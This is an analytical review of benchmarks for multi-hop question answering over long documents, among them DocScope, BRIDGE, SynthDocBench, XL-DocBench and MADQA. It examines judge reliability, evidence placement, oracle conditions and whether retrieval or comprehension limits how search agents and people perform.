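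The scoring rules favour larger boxes. The judge gives full credit for a region no matter how much unrelated material the box contains, and the precision formula doesn't penalise size either. By my reading, a model that drew one box around each entire page would get close to 100% on strict F1. So a low region score may only mean that a model draws tight boxes that often miss.

The judge is also strict about facts, and accepts one only if it comes directly before a citation in the required format. A model that writes "on page 5" in plain words gets no credit, even if the fact and the page are right. Intern-S1-Pro's service limited the number of images, so Feng and colleagues merged each document into 20 composite pictures. For 88.9% of the model's correct answers, the pages, boxes and facts were all incomplete. I suspect this is mostly because the model couldn't tell which page was which.

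Errors by the judges also add up over a chain. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 89.5% of 190 regions, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed with them on 93.1% of facts when it judged several at a time. If the judges made independent mistakes at these rates, a flawless chain of four regions and five facts would pass only about 45% of the time (0.895⁴ × 0.931⁵). The true figure could be quite different, since the judges may make fewer mistakes on good evidence. The human annotators also disagreed with each other, most of all about regions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 for regions, 0.61 for facts and 0.89 for final answers.

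A missing gold page is better evidence of a shortcut than a missing box, because a model can easily write a page number. In the invented report, a model that cites only page 2 has skipped the map and the table. But a model that reads a second copy of the map on page 17 would also fail, although it combined the evidence as intended. Four annotators reviewed 150 cases to see whether the gold evidence was complete. In 2.7% of cases the gold annotations lacked something necessary, and in 10.7% another page could also have supported the answer.

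The 29% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a user could check a correct answer from GPT-5.4 by following its citations to the exact spot, but a poor estimate of how often the model combined the evidence. Even a complete chain doesn't show that a model combined the evidence, since it could take its answer from a summary sentence and cite the other pages as well.

When a model answered correctly without citing a gold page, removing that page and asking again would be a more direct test. DocScope's annotations would make this easy.

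### Evidence in distant places

Feng and colleagues also examined how accuracy varied with the layout of the gold pages. Accuracy generally fell as the number of gold pages rose, though not steadily. It fell more clearly with larger gaps between neighbouring gold pages and with more separate clusters of them. Whether the evidence came early or late in the document made no clear difference.

For example, a question with evidence on pages 10, 11 and 12 has one cluster, while a question with evidence on pages 10, 30 and 31 has two clusters separated by 19 pages. According to these results, the second question should be harder, although both need three pages.

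In VL-DocIR, by contrast, the distance between two pages of one document made little difference to whether the retriever found them. A retriever scores each page separately, so distance has no direct effect on the scores. A model that reads the whole document has to connect the pages, which may be harder when much material separates them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that integrating dispersed evidence is the main difficulty. I think the results suggest this but don't establish it. Evidence in several clusters requires at least that many gold pages, and each additional page is another chance to misread something. Because the analysis treats each factor separately, it can't show how much the number of clusters matters when the number of pages stays the same. The kind of question may also vary with the number of clusters. For instance, a question about how many photographs a report contains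 has scattered evidence and also requires a difficult count.

The strongest models tested on DocScope are from early 2026, but a different benchmark suggests that newer models still leave things out when they draw on many sources. The benchmark, MLCR-AA, uses questions about long and fragmented medical records. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a top accuracy of 98.9%, by GPT-6.2 Sol, a top completeness of 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5, and a top pass rate of 43.9%, by Claude Fable 5.2. If the measures mean what their names suggest, the best models make few false statements about the records but miss about a third of what they should report. They may not find the missing information, or they may judge it unimportant.

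### Supplying the pages, regions and facts

To find out which stage causes the most wrong answers, Feng and colleagues gave four models the gold evidence in three steps. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL-235B and Ministral3-8B.

1. **Gold pages.** The model receives only the pages with evidence. This raised accuracy by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.6 for Qwen3-VL-235B.
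2. **Gold regions.** The prompt also gives the coordinates of the marked boxes, as text. This added little to the gain from the pages.
3. **Gold facts.** The prompt also states the facts in those boxes. This produced the largest gain for all four models and brought Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0% and Ministral3-8B to 78.6%. In the ordinary test they had scored 70.5% and 36.2%.

Finding pages thus accounts for about 4 of the roughly 21 points between Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on the ordinary test and the last step. It was a bigger problem for the weaker Qwen model.

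Feng and colleagues infer that the main bottleneck is extracting facts, and that locating regions matters much less. The second claim is doubtful, because the models received the regions only as coordinates, and a model that can't write accurate coordinates may not be able to use them either. On FoveDoc-Bench, red boxes around the evidence barely helped a small model, while image crops of the same passages helped a lot. Crops would have been a fairer way to supply the regions here too.

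Supplying the facts saves the model from reading the page and, because everything else on the page is left out, from choosing between the rows of a table. If a question needs only one fact, that fact may be the answer. The gain in the last step therefore can't be attributed to better reading alone.

With all the facts in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got 8% of the questions wrong and Ministral3-8B got 21% wrong. These errors come closest to failures of composition, since the model had every fact and only had to combine them, but some will be misunderstood questions, arithmetic mistakes or faults in the gold answers. Combining a few short statements is also easier than combining facts from pages 4 and 31 of a report, so 8% may underestimate how often composition fails in ordinary use.

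Feng and colleagues manually classified nearly 200 errors from the same four models. When a model found the right region but stated a wrong fact, 76.5% of the errors were misreadings of text, tables or other visual material. When the evidence was mostly usable but the final answer was wrong, 30.3% of the errors came from misunderstanding the question and 27.3% from faulty reasoning or calculation. These percentages are shares within each stage, so they don't show which stage fails most often, but they are consistent with the large gain from supplying facts.

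### BRIDGE: hops through scientific papers

*BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, March 2026) focuses on hops rather than boxes. It has 11,857 questions about 262 computer science papers. Each question has an annotated sequence of evidence from text, tables and figures, and the questions include both chains and fan-outs.

There are three types of question. Causal questions ask for reasons, such as why the researchers used only some types of fallacy. Comparative questions ask for a comparison of two or more things, usually numbers. Abstractive questions ask for a summary that draws on the whole paper, such as how the kinds of explanation change as tasks become more subjective.

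Language models wrote the questions, and another model served as judge in a filter meant to remove those with "single-hop shortcuts". The results still include a few hundred questions labelled as one-hop, so the filter did not remove all of them. One of the printed examples asks which of two tasks in "Fig 3" has the larger value, which a reader can probably answer from that figure alone, and the question names the figure.

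Qwen-Plus, a language model, rates each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness and for faithfulness to the evidence. The table gives the average correctness scores. Scores without retrieval are from the best of three prompting methods for each model. In the last column, Gemini received only the three pages that the retriever ColPali ranked highest.

| Type of question | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 with retrieved pages |
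|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4.94 | 4.59 | 3.07 |
| Abstractive | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.06 |
| Comparative | 3.71 | 3.28 | 1.02 |

Comparisons were hardest for both models. A comparison needs every value it compares, and swapping two of them reverses the answer, whereas a paper often gives the reason for a decision in one place. Retrieval also hurt most on comparisons, probably because the top three pages often lacked one of the values. Xiang and colleagues can't confirm this explanation because they don't report how often those pages contained all the evidence, and they ran no oracle condition.

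### How far to trust the judge

Xiang and colleagues don't report how Qwen-Plus's grades compare with those of human graders, so it isn't clear what a difference of half a point means. The evidence score also doesn't show whether an answer is based on a complete chain of evidence. When Gemini made comparisons using retrieved pages, it averaged 1.02 for correctness but 2.95 for fidelity. An answer can be faithful to the one page the model received and still be wrong because the other page was missing.

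ChatGPT-5's fidelity averaged about 4.6 out of 5, which seems inconsistent with the low rates of complete chains on DocScope. The documents and models differ, but I think the gap comes mainly from the grading. A general rating can be high when most of the evidence is right, while DocScope's measure fails a chain for a single missing region. The judge may also have rated the evidence more generously when it rated the answer highly, but we can't tell without human ratings.

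Scores aren't fully comparable across models either, because they cover different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5's results include 1,908 comparison questions and Qwen3's only 102. Qwen3's results are almost entirely about causal questions, the easiest type for the strongest models. Gemma 3's cover fewer than 800 questions of any type. Comparing question types within one model is safer, although Qwen3 did slightly worse on abstractive questions than on comparison questions.

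### Hops and page depth

Correctness barely changed when questions required more than two hops. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.55 for correctness on two-hop questions and 4.54 on longer ones, and Gemini 3 averaged 4.18 on both. Both models did worst on one-hop questions, at 3.66 and 2.98, though there were only about 200 of these. Longer chains did not consistently lower scores on CRIT either. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the evidence for causal questions is often close together, and in that case extra hops may require little more than reading the next paragraph.

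The position of the evidence mattered more. These are ChatGPT-5's scores, grouped by the furthest page with evidence:

| Furthest evidence page | Questions | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3,338 | 4.87 |
| 3–5 | 2,739 | 4.54 |
| 6–10 | 2,636 | 4.32 |
| 11–20 | 1,399 | 3.94 |
| 21 or later | 33 | 3.30 |

Xiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of searching long inputs. But a question with evidence on several pages is more likely to have some of it late in the paper, so the number of pages may explain part of the decline. Tables may explain another part, because computer science papers tend to put their tables of results in the later pages, and ChatGPT-5 scored lower when the main evidence was a table (4.18) than when it was a figure (4.71) or text (4.81). Feng and colleagues found no clear effect of average position on DocScope, which also suggests that depth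 alone isn't the cause. Researchers need to move the same evidence around in documents of a fixed length to separate these explanations, as SynthDocBench does.

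## SynthDocBench and XL-DocBench: longer documents and evidence in the middle

When a model fails on a long real document, the cause is hard to identify because long files differ from short ones in more than length. A 200-page annual report has a different layout from a ten-page brochure and more tables and charts, and readers ask different questions about it. Scores on BRIDGE fell when the evidence was deeper in a paper, and scores on DocScope fell when it was more scattered, but the questions changed too. SynthDocBench uses artificial documents to separate these causes, while XL-DocBench tests models on real files of up to 2,303 pages.

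### How SynthDocBench makes its reports

Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *SynthDocBench*, generated 200 reports and 1,788 questions. The process, published in July 2026, has four main steps:

1. A language model collects material on a topic and organises it into sections.
2. Software chooses one of six layouts, such as an academic paper, a magazine or a dashboard. The choice depends on the topic 60% of the time and is random the other 40%, so that a topic doesn't always come with the same layout.
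3. The software draws each chart and stores its values in a hidden record.
4. A model writes questions from the text and the hidden records, which also supply the answers.

The tested models receive only images of the pages. A third of the questions are about a single chart, a third are cross-modal (about a chart and a related passage elsewhere), and a third are multi-hop, with two to four pieces of evidence.

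Verma and colleagues tried to vary length, layout, content and question type independently, but only partly succeeded. The reports range from 24 to 91 pages, averaging 51, but none has more than 45% more words than another. The extra pages probably come mostly from charts and spacious layouts, so length still varies with the other factors.

GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 10, and a grade of at least 6 counted as correct. These are the percentages of correct answers:

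| Model | All questions | Single chart | Cross-modal | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5 | 75.9 | 62.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 65.5 | 71.3 | 56.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.6 | 64.2 | 50.3 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 38.7 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 45.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 38.3 | 45.6 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 33.7 |
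| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 16.2 | 6.7 | 1.2 |

Cross-modal questions were the hardest for every model except the smallest, but this isn't good evidence that models struggle to combine text and charts. One sample question quotes the text's claim that a distribution drops sharply, names the figure, and asks for the exact drop between two bars, so a model can answer it from the chart alone. All six models shown for this example got it wrong, mostly by misreading the bars.

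### Length and position

The abstract reports "sharp degradation with document length", but the paper compares scores by question difficulty rather than report length, so its results don't show that longer reports are harder. Seven of the eight models did worse on the hardest of the five difficulty levels than on the easiest, though their scores didn't fall steadily. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 38.2% on the first level, 36.0% on the fourth and 15.4% on the fifth.

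The number of pages in each image could matter far more. Verma and colleagues normally joined five pages into one tall image. On the same reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.9% with one page per image and 79.2% with ten. GPT-4o's score changed by only about four points across the same settings.

For position, Verma and colleagues divided the single-chart questions according to whether the chart was in the first, middle or last third of the report's charts:

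| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8 | 71.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4 | 57.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 41.9 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.4 | 13.5 | 18.8 |

These results don't match the abstract, which mentions seven models and reports that the middle third was hardest for five of six. The main results and a summary on the *SynthDocBench* Hugging Face page both cover eight models. The counts out of six probably come from an earlier round of tests, since several of the paper's supplementary tables leave out GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-VL-122B.

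In the table, the middle third is hardest for five of the eight models and tied with the last third as hardest for GPT-4o. Among the original six models, it is hardest for three, or four counting the tie. The abstract also gives 8.3 points as the steepest decline from early to late, but the table shows declines of 16.0 points for Qwen3.5-VL-122B and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only four of the eight models declined.

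Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 53.2% when the chart was in the first third of the document, 46.6% when it was in the middle third and 49.9% when it was in the last. Each third has only about 200 questions, so for one model a difference of less than about nine points could easily be chance. Verma and colleagues didn't move the same chart to different places, so the charts in the middle may have been harder. Since each question was about one chart, these results don't show how position affects combining evidence.

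### Charts in long documents

Verma and colleagues also report that models read charts much less accurately in long documents. On ChartQA, an older benchmark of isolated charts, they list 88.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.7% for GPT-4o, compared with 75.9% and 45.7% on SynthDocBench's chart questions. But SynthDocBench uses different charts, including some unusual types, and its questions often require exact values. An oracle condition that shows each chart alone would measure how much of the drop comes from the surrounding pages.

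In some mistakes, the models probably found the right chart but read the wrong part of it. For example, one chart shows that a detector identified 26% of AI-written text and missed 74%. When asked what percentage the detector missed, two Qwen models answered 26%.

Verma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the extracted text without images. Its score on single-chart questions fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, but its score on multi-hop questions rose from 36.0% to 79.8%. GPT-4o could therefore answer most of the multi-hop questions from text alone. This doesn't prove that it combined evidence from distant pages, because the text was limited to 60,000 characters, probably about half of an average report. GPT-4o may also have already known some of the facts, since the reports draw on real topics. A closed-book run would help check for this prior knowledge.

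### Overfitting or artificial documents?

Verma and colleagues suggest that models may be overfitting to older benchmarks, learning their peculiarities rather than a general skill. Most of the tested models score above 90% on DocVQA, but its questions concern single pages, so lower scores on 51-page reports are expected. MMLongBench-Doc is a closer comparison, and three of the six models with a listed score did better on SynthDocBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.5% on SynthDocBench and 45.1% on MMLongBench-Doc, whereas overfitting to the older benchmark should have made its MMLongBench-Doc score the higher of the two.

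Writing new questions in the same way about similar but unpublished documents would provide better evidence. If models scored much lower on these than on the original questions, overfitting would be a likely explanation. Researchers could also change the names and numbers in an old benchmark, as Tao and colleagues did for *REALHOP*.

The artificial documents could explain some of the results instead. The software that drew the charts is common on the web, so Gemini may have seen many similar charts in training, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. Redrawing the same data with other software would test this. The instructions also affected scores. Removing the default system prompt, which told the model to answer in two to four sentences, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on multi-hop questions from 33.7% to 51.5%.

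### XL-DocBench: questions about very long files

*XL-DocBench*, published in August 2026, has 1,519 questions about 331 real documents, including legal, financial, medical and technical files. Half of the questions involve at least 211 pages, and the maximum is 2,303 pages across several related documents.

Software first arranged each document as a tree of chapters, sections and pages. A model then wrote questions from several branches, and another model checked whether removing one branch made each question unanswerable. Finally, 194 experts checked the answers against the full documents and marked the gold pages. Of 3,550 candidate questions, 2,104 passed this review, and a further filter removed the easier ones.

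The experts' labels show that the automatic check was unreliable. The model had proposed an average of 9.1 evidence pages per question, but the experts marked only 2.3. They marked several pages for 1,103 of the final questions but only one page for the other 416 (27.4%), even though the check should have removed questions that one chapter could answer.

The questions fall into twelve types:

- **Core:** comparison and reference chains.
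- **Structural:** ranking, coverage and reconciliation.
- **Advanced:** set difference, unanswerable questions, temporal reasoning, compliance, counterfactuals, aggregation and consistency.

Each question also has a scoring rule based on its answer type. A whole number must match exactly, a decimal must fall within a stated tolerance, and a text answer may match any of several accepted names. If a question is unanswerable, the model must decline to answer. However, the published outline of the scoring program is more lenient. It accepts any number within 5% of the expected one and any text that contains the expected answer, so a model could get credit for listing several candidates.

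### One-pass reading and retrieval pipelines

The best system combined GPT-5.4 with SimpleDoc, the agent that gathers pages step by step, and scored 44.0%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 can each take about a million tokens, enough to read most of these documents in one pass. With extracted text, GPT-5.4 scored 37.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.8%. With page images, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9%.

The overall scores hide an important difference, because the pipelines were less likely to decline unanswerable questions. These make up about 14% of the benchmark, which is enough to calculate scores for the rest:

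| System | Unanswerable | All questions | Answerable (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, page images | 44.9 | 26.9 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4, text | 70.6 | 37.3 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text | 66.8 | 39.8 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 with DeepRead | 27.6 | 32.2 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 with MDocAgent | 22.0 | 35.0 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with SimpleDoc | 57.0 | 40.6 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 with SimpleDoc | 60.7 | 44.0 | 41 |

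GPT-5.4 appears to do worse with MDocAgent, which divides the work among several agents, than when it reads the text in one pass, but on answerable questions it did about five points better with MDocAgent. SimpleDoc's lead over one-pass reading with GPT-5.4 also grows from 6.7 points to about 9 when only answerable questions are counted. SimpleDoc helped Claude Opus 4.6 much less.

*XL-DocBench* plots accuracy by number of evidence pages but doesn't give an overall score for the 1,103 multi-page questions. Given its total score, GPT-5.4 with SimpleDoc must have answered between 23% and 61% of them correctly. The lower figure assumes it got every single-page question right, and the higher figure assumes it got every one wrong.

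Questions that require keeping track of a set of items were especially hard. The best scores of any system were 30.8% on coverage, 35.8% on ranking and 36.4% on set difference, compared with 55.2% on counterfactuals. Evidence in several documents wasn't always harder to use than evidence in one. When reading text, GPT-5.4 scored 43.0% on cross-document questions and 36.6% on the others.

All the models that read the documents directly did worse on longer ones. Truncation can't explain most of this drop for the models with million-token context windows, since only 51 questions involve more than 1,000 pages. But these are real documents, so the longer ones may also have harder questions.

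On VELD-QA, Sourati and colleagues also found that SimpleDoc helped GPT-5.4, which scored 77.9% with it, 72.3% when reading all the pages and 78.8% when given only the gold pages. Retrieval also gets worse as documents get longer. The share of gold pages in ColPali's top three results fell from 88.2% for documents of up to 20 pages to 78.9% for those of 101 to 300 pages. The newest models in that test did better with whole documents than with the top three pages.

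### Adding pages without changing the question

A more direct way to measure the effect of length is to keep the question and its evidence the same and add other material. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, did this with 270 questions from MMLongBench-Doc that models can answer from text or tables. They added four whole documents, either on similar topics or chosen without regard to topic. All the models received extracted text, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers:

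| Model | Original document | With four random documents | With four similar documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding random documents raised the median length from 35 pages to 135 but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.7 points. Adding similar documents lowered accuracy more for two of the three models. So for these models, the content of the extra pages seems to matter at least as much as their number.

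Document length may matter more when models read page images. Li and colleagues, who built InSight-doc, found that Qwen3-VL's score on LongDocURL fell from 70.5% to 63.9% when they removed a limit on the number of pages. Removing the limit made much less difference on MMLongBench-Doc.

*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* starts with only the gold pages, as images and text, and adds up to 18 other pages from the same document. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.2%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 46.1% to 31.4%. The first three added pages caused more than half of Qwen's loss. This may partly explain why the effect in MUDDLE was small, since the models tested there already had a whole document to search before Luo and colleagues added more.

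Adding 18 extra pages lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score by about 11 points. But even with only the gold pages to read, the model scored 66.4% on single-hop questions and 44.9% on multi-hop ones. Length can't explain this 21.5-point gap, and position probably explains little of it. On LongDocURL, the first three extra pages narrowed the gap from 11.0 points to 7.1 because they lowered single-hop scores more than multi-hop scores.

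As with the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, having two chances to make a mistake could account for most of the remaining gap, since 0.664² is 44.1%. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a failure to combine evidence.

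## MADQA: search agents and people given the same questions

In most of the tests so far, the model either received the document or got pages from a single search. If a question needs two pages, a search agent can find one, notice what is missing and look for the other, or it can keep trying different words until both turn up. MADQA, released in March 2026, gives search agents and people the same questions about a collection of PDFs and records every search, which helps show whether repeated search can substitute for planning.

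### The questions

The software company Snowflake built MADQA with partners including the University of Oxford, according to Snowflake's *Accuracy at What Cost?* (2026). The MADQA paper, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, describes 2,250 questions about 800 PDFs totaling 18,619 pages. The PDFs include tax forms, court filings, restaurant menus and school yearbooks. The researchers looked for groups of up to 30 related documents, such as successive annual reports, so that questions could involve comparing them.

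Professional annotators wrote all the questions, of which 8.3% are cross-page and 9.0% are cross-document. A system that got all the cross-page and cross-document questions wrong could still score 82.7% on the full benchmark, so the overall score mostly measures how well a system finds and reads a single page.

One cross-document question asks for the total surplus revenue from building permits in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. No single document covers all six years, so the intended route has three steps:

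1. Find the 2018 report, which covers 2014 to 2018.
2. Notice that 2019 is missing and find the 2019 report.
3. Add up the figures for the six years.

*How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, a conference talk by Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026), gives the answer as $321 million. This is a fan-out question. An agent that stops at the first report leaves out a year, and one that adds the totals from both reports may count some years twice.

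The annotators listed the smallest set of pages they thought an answer needed, but the researchers did not test these sets by removing a page and asking the question again. If another document in the collection gave the six-year total, an agent could copy it, just as a model could copy the sentence on page 2 of the invented annual report.

### Word overlap and guessing

A question that shares distinctive words with its gold pages is easy to search for. To check for this, the researchers took single words, word pairs and three-word runs from each question and counted the pages that contained at least one of them:

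| Match | Pages found (median) | Share of found pages that are gold | Share of gold pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 4,125 | 0.03% | 99% |
| Word pairs | 24 | 2.6% | 86% |
| Three-word runs | 1 | 1.9% | 51% |

The MADQA paper concludes that the benchmark requires semantic understanding and not just word matching. Recognising the right page does require it, but the middle row suggests that finding that page is often fairly easy. Word pairs lead to 86% of the gold pages, usually among about 24 candidates, and the agents in this study could look at up to 45 pages per question.

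The researchers also had six models answer the questions without any documents. The models got 11.2% right on average, ranging from 9.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15.2% for GPT-5. The researchers attribute about 3 points of the average to luck on yes/no and two-way questions and about 8 to memory. For example, GPT-5 correctly answered from memory that the restaurant Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934.

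They infer that when a model scores over 80% with the documents, the other 70 points come from comprehension. But as with DocHop-QA, a question-only test can't detect shortcuts inside the documents. The guessing scores also combine single-page questions with the rest, so they don't show how often models skip a hop by answering from memory.

### How agents and people searched

The main agents search with BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by shared words, much like tf-idf, but also adjusts for the length of the page. Each agent works in a loop:

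1. The model reads the question and writes a query, which can include exact phrases or words to exclude.
2. The search tool ranks every page by its OCR text and returns images of the top five.
3. The model either gives an answer with page citations or writes another query.
4. In the tenth round, it has to answer.

An agent can therefore make nine searches and see at most 45 page images.

People answered the 500 test questions with the same search engine as the agents. The paper describes the conditions as identical, but people also had a PDF viewer. Once a search led them to a document, they could turn to any page in it. An agent saw only the pages its searches returned, so it might need several more queries to find something two pages further on.

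### Results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first four systems use the BM25 loop. File Search is a ready-made service from Google or OpenAI that retrieves material and answers in one call.

| System | All questions | Cross-page | Cross-document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, agent | 82.2 | 66.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 80.6 | 66.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5, agent | 77.7 | 60.1 | 74.0 |
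| GPT-5.2, agent | 67.8 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, File Search | 78.6 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2, File Search | 50.0 | 39.5 | 23.0 |
| People with the search tool | 82.2 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
| People given the gold pages | 99.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Borchmann and colleagues presented MADQA in July 2026 with the same scores as in March. The published results therefore cover only models at least a generation older than the newest ones of December 2026.

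Gemini 3 Pro and people tied overall, but people did almost 13 points better on cross-page questions. The PDF viewer may explain much of this lead, since someone who has found one of the pages can leaf through the document for the other. Leafing helps less when the second page is in another file, and people had no lead on cross-document questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat them by 10 points.

Searching repeatedly didn't always help either. On cross-page questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points higher with File Search than as an agent. The paper gives each score a margin of error of almost 4 points, so some of this difference could be chance. The two systems also search differently. File Search compares the meaning of passages and not only their words. It may also rewrite queries internally, but Google doesn't disclose how it works.

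With GPT-5.2, the agent loop scored far higher than OpenAI's service, especially on cross-document questions, where its score was more than twice as high. So how much an agent helps depends a lot on the system it replaces.

### Choosing the test questions

How the researchers selected the 500 test questions affects the comparison with people. They ran 16 models on all 2,250 questions and reserved a fifth of the test set for questions that at most one in ten models got right. They chose most of the other test questions because those questions separated strong models from weak ones. OxRML's dataset page, *MADQA*, lists 1,550 of the remaining questions for training and 200 for development.

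The paper describes the reserved fifth as questions that no current model can solve. That can't be literally true under the final scoring, because Gemini 3 Pro scored above 80%, which would be impossible if it had failed all of those questions. The researchers selected them using a stricter score based on matching text, and found that 35% of the answers given zero by that score were correct.

Borchmann and colleagues included many questions in the test set that were hard for models, but they selected none for being hard for people. A tie on these questions therefore suggests that Gemini 3 Pro might have done better than people on a random sample. The selection also makes the ceiling near 80% weak evidence about the limits of search, and the researchers said in their talk that 80% for the best models was their target.

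### The same score on different questions

People and Gemini 3 Pro had the same score but often got different questions right. Of the 500 questions, 54 were solved only by people and 53 only by the model.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two test takers each got about 83% right and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 71% of the questions. People and Gemini agreed on 78.6%, about a quarter of the way from 71% to 100%. The reported kappa is 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar scores.

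*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* interprets the low kappa between people and agents as evidence of different competencies. That may be right, but careless mistakes would also lower kappa. For example, one person was asked which types of trousers a company's dress code did not allow and listed the permitted ones. If a second group of people had answered the same questions, their agreement with the first group would show how much of the difference is specific to models.

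Borchmann and colleagues suggest that people and agents could do better together. On about 93% of the questions, at least one of the two was right, but a combined system would reach that score only if it always picked the correct answer when they disagreed.

### Evidence on dissimilar pages

The researchers also tested whether questions are harder when their gold pages have little in common. They turned each page into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the distance between the vectors. The table gives the average accuracy of five models on the multi-hop questions from the whole benchmark:

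| Distance between gold pages | Cross-page questions | Correct (%) | Cross-document questions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.15 | 29 | 72.4 | 18 | 80.0 |
| 0.15–0.3 | 38 | 71.1 | 17 | 80.0 |
| 0.3–0.45 | 51 | 56.9 | 26 | 77.7 |
| 0.45–0.6 | 45 | 64.0 | 43 | 77.2 |
| Over 0.6 | 23 | 34.8 | 82 | 72.4 |

Accuracy on cross-page questions was 38 points lower when the pages were most dissimilar than when they were most similar. The paper's conclusion that semantic discontinuity drives failure is too strong. The 38-point drop comes from comparing 29 questions with 23, accuracy doesn't fall steadily between those two groups, and the correlation is weak (−0.26). On cross-document questions, the drop is less than 8 points.

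The drop on dissimilar pages could also come from search rather than from combining evidence, because a query that finds one page may miss the other. Researchers could test this by giving the models both gold pages and seeing whether the drop remains.

The number of pages between two pieces of evidence made almost no difference (a correlation of −0.06). This makes sense for a search agent, because it can retrieve pages 4 and 31 together without reading the pages between them.

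### What the oracle gap measures

People scored 99.4% when given the gold pages, but both people and the best agent scored 82.2% when they had to search. The paper calls this difference of about 17 points the "oracle gap" and takes it as evidence that retrieval, rather than reasoning, is the main bottleneck.

The people had the right pages and the models didn't, so the gap between them doesn't show how well a model would reason with those pages. Measuring that requires an oracle condition, in which models receive the gold pages. The researchers gave GPT-5 the gold pages to look for faulty annotations, but did not report its accuracy. In DocScope's oracle test, giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the gold pages raised its accuracy by just 4.1 points.

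MADQA's own error analysis also points to problems beyond retrieval. It sorts wrong answers by their citations:

- **Retrieval failure.** The answer cites no gold document.
- **Navigation failure.** It cites a gold document but no gold page.
- **Comprehension failure.** It cites at least one gold page but is still wrong.

Comprehension failures made up 28.8% of the errors across 17 agents, and a larger share for some of the strongest agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the wrong document in 4.0% of its answers and misused the right page in 8.6%. The latter are comprehension failures, and they account for over two-fifths of its errors. If perfect search fixed all its other errors, it would score about 91%, still well below 99.4%.

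By this measure, even the people's gap comes more from comprehension than from retrieval. They failed to find the right document for 2.2% of the questions and the right page for 4.6%, but had comprehension failures on 9.4%. Nearly all of the comprehension failures disappeared when people received the gold pages. The researchers suggest that people concentrate better when they are already in the right place. If that's also true of models, the oracle condition would improve their reading as well as remove the need to search.

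The categories don't cleanly separate search failures from comprehension failures on multi-hop questions. One person was asked whether a sodium level was normal and found the test result, but not the page with the normal range. Under these rules, that would count as a comprehension failure, because finding one gold page was enough. Complete-evidence recall would have shown that evidence was missing.

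The analysis can also be wrong in the other direction, because a model that saw the gold page but cited another counts as having failed to find it.

### The first query

After one query, people had answered about 50% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro about 12%. Snowflake treats this as a sign that people search strategically and agents use brute force.

The first query led people to a gold document about 80% of the time and Gemini about 70%, so the quality of that query doesn't explain most of the gap. People could then leaf through the document without making another query. Gemini may also have found some answers with its first query but searched again to check them, and the accuracy curve seems to count a question only after the model has answered it.

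Snowflake also claims that agents work about five times as hard as people, because agents needed up to nine rounds of search and people typically needed one or two. This compares the agents' maximum with the typical number for people. Comparing the average number of pages viewed per question would be fairer, because it would include the pages that people leafed through.

### Effort against accuracy

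The researchers use the Kuiper statistic to measure how accuracy varies with effort, which they usually count in searches or other tool calls. They sort the questions from least effort to most and keep a running total of how far the results depart from the average:

*D*ₖ = Σ (*y*ⱼ − *ȳ*), summed over the first *k* questions,

where *y*ⱼ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *ȳ* is the overall accuracy. The total starts at *D*₀ = 0. The Kuiper statistic *K* is the highest value of *D* minus the lowest.

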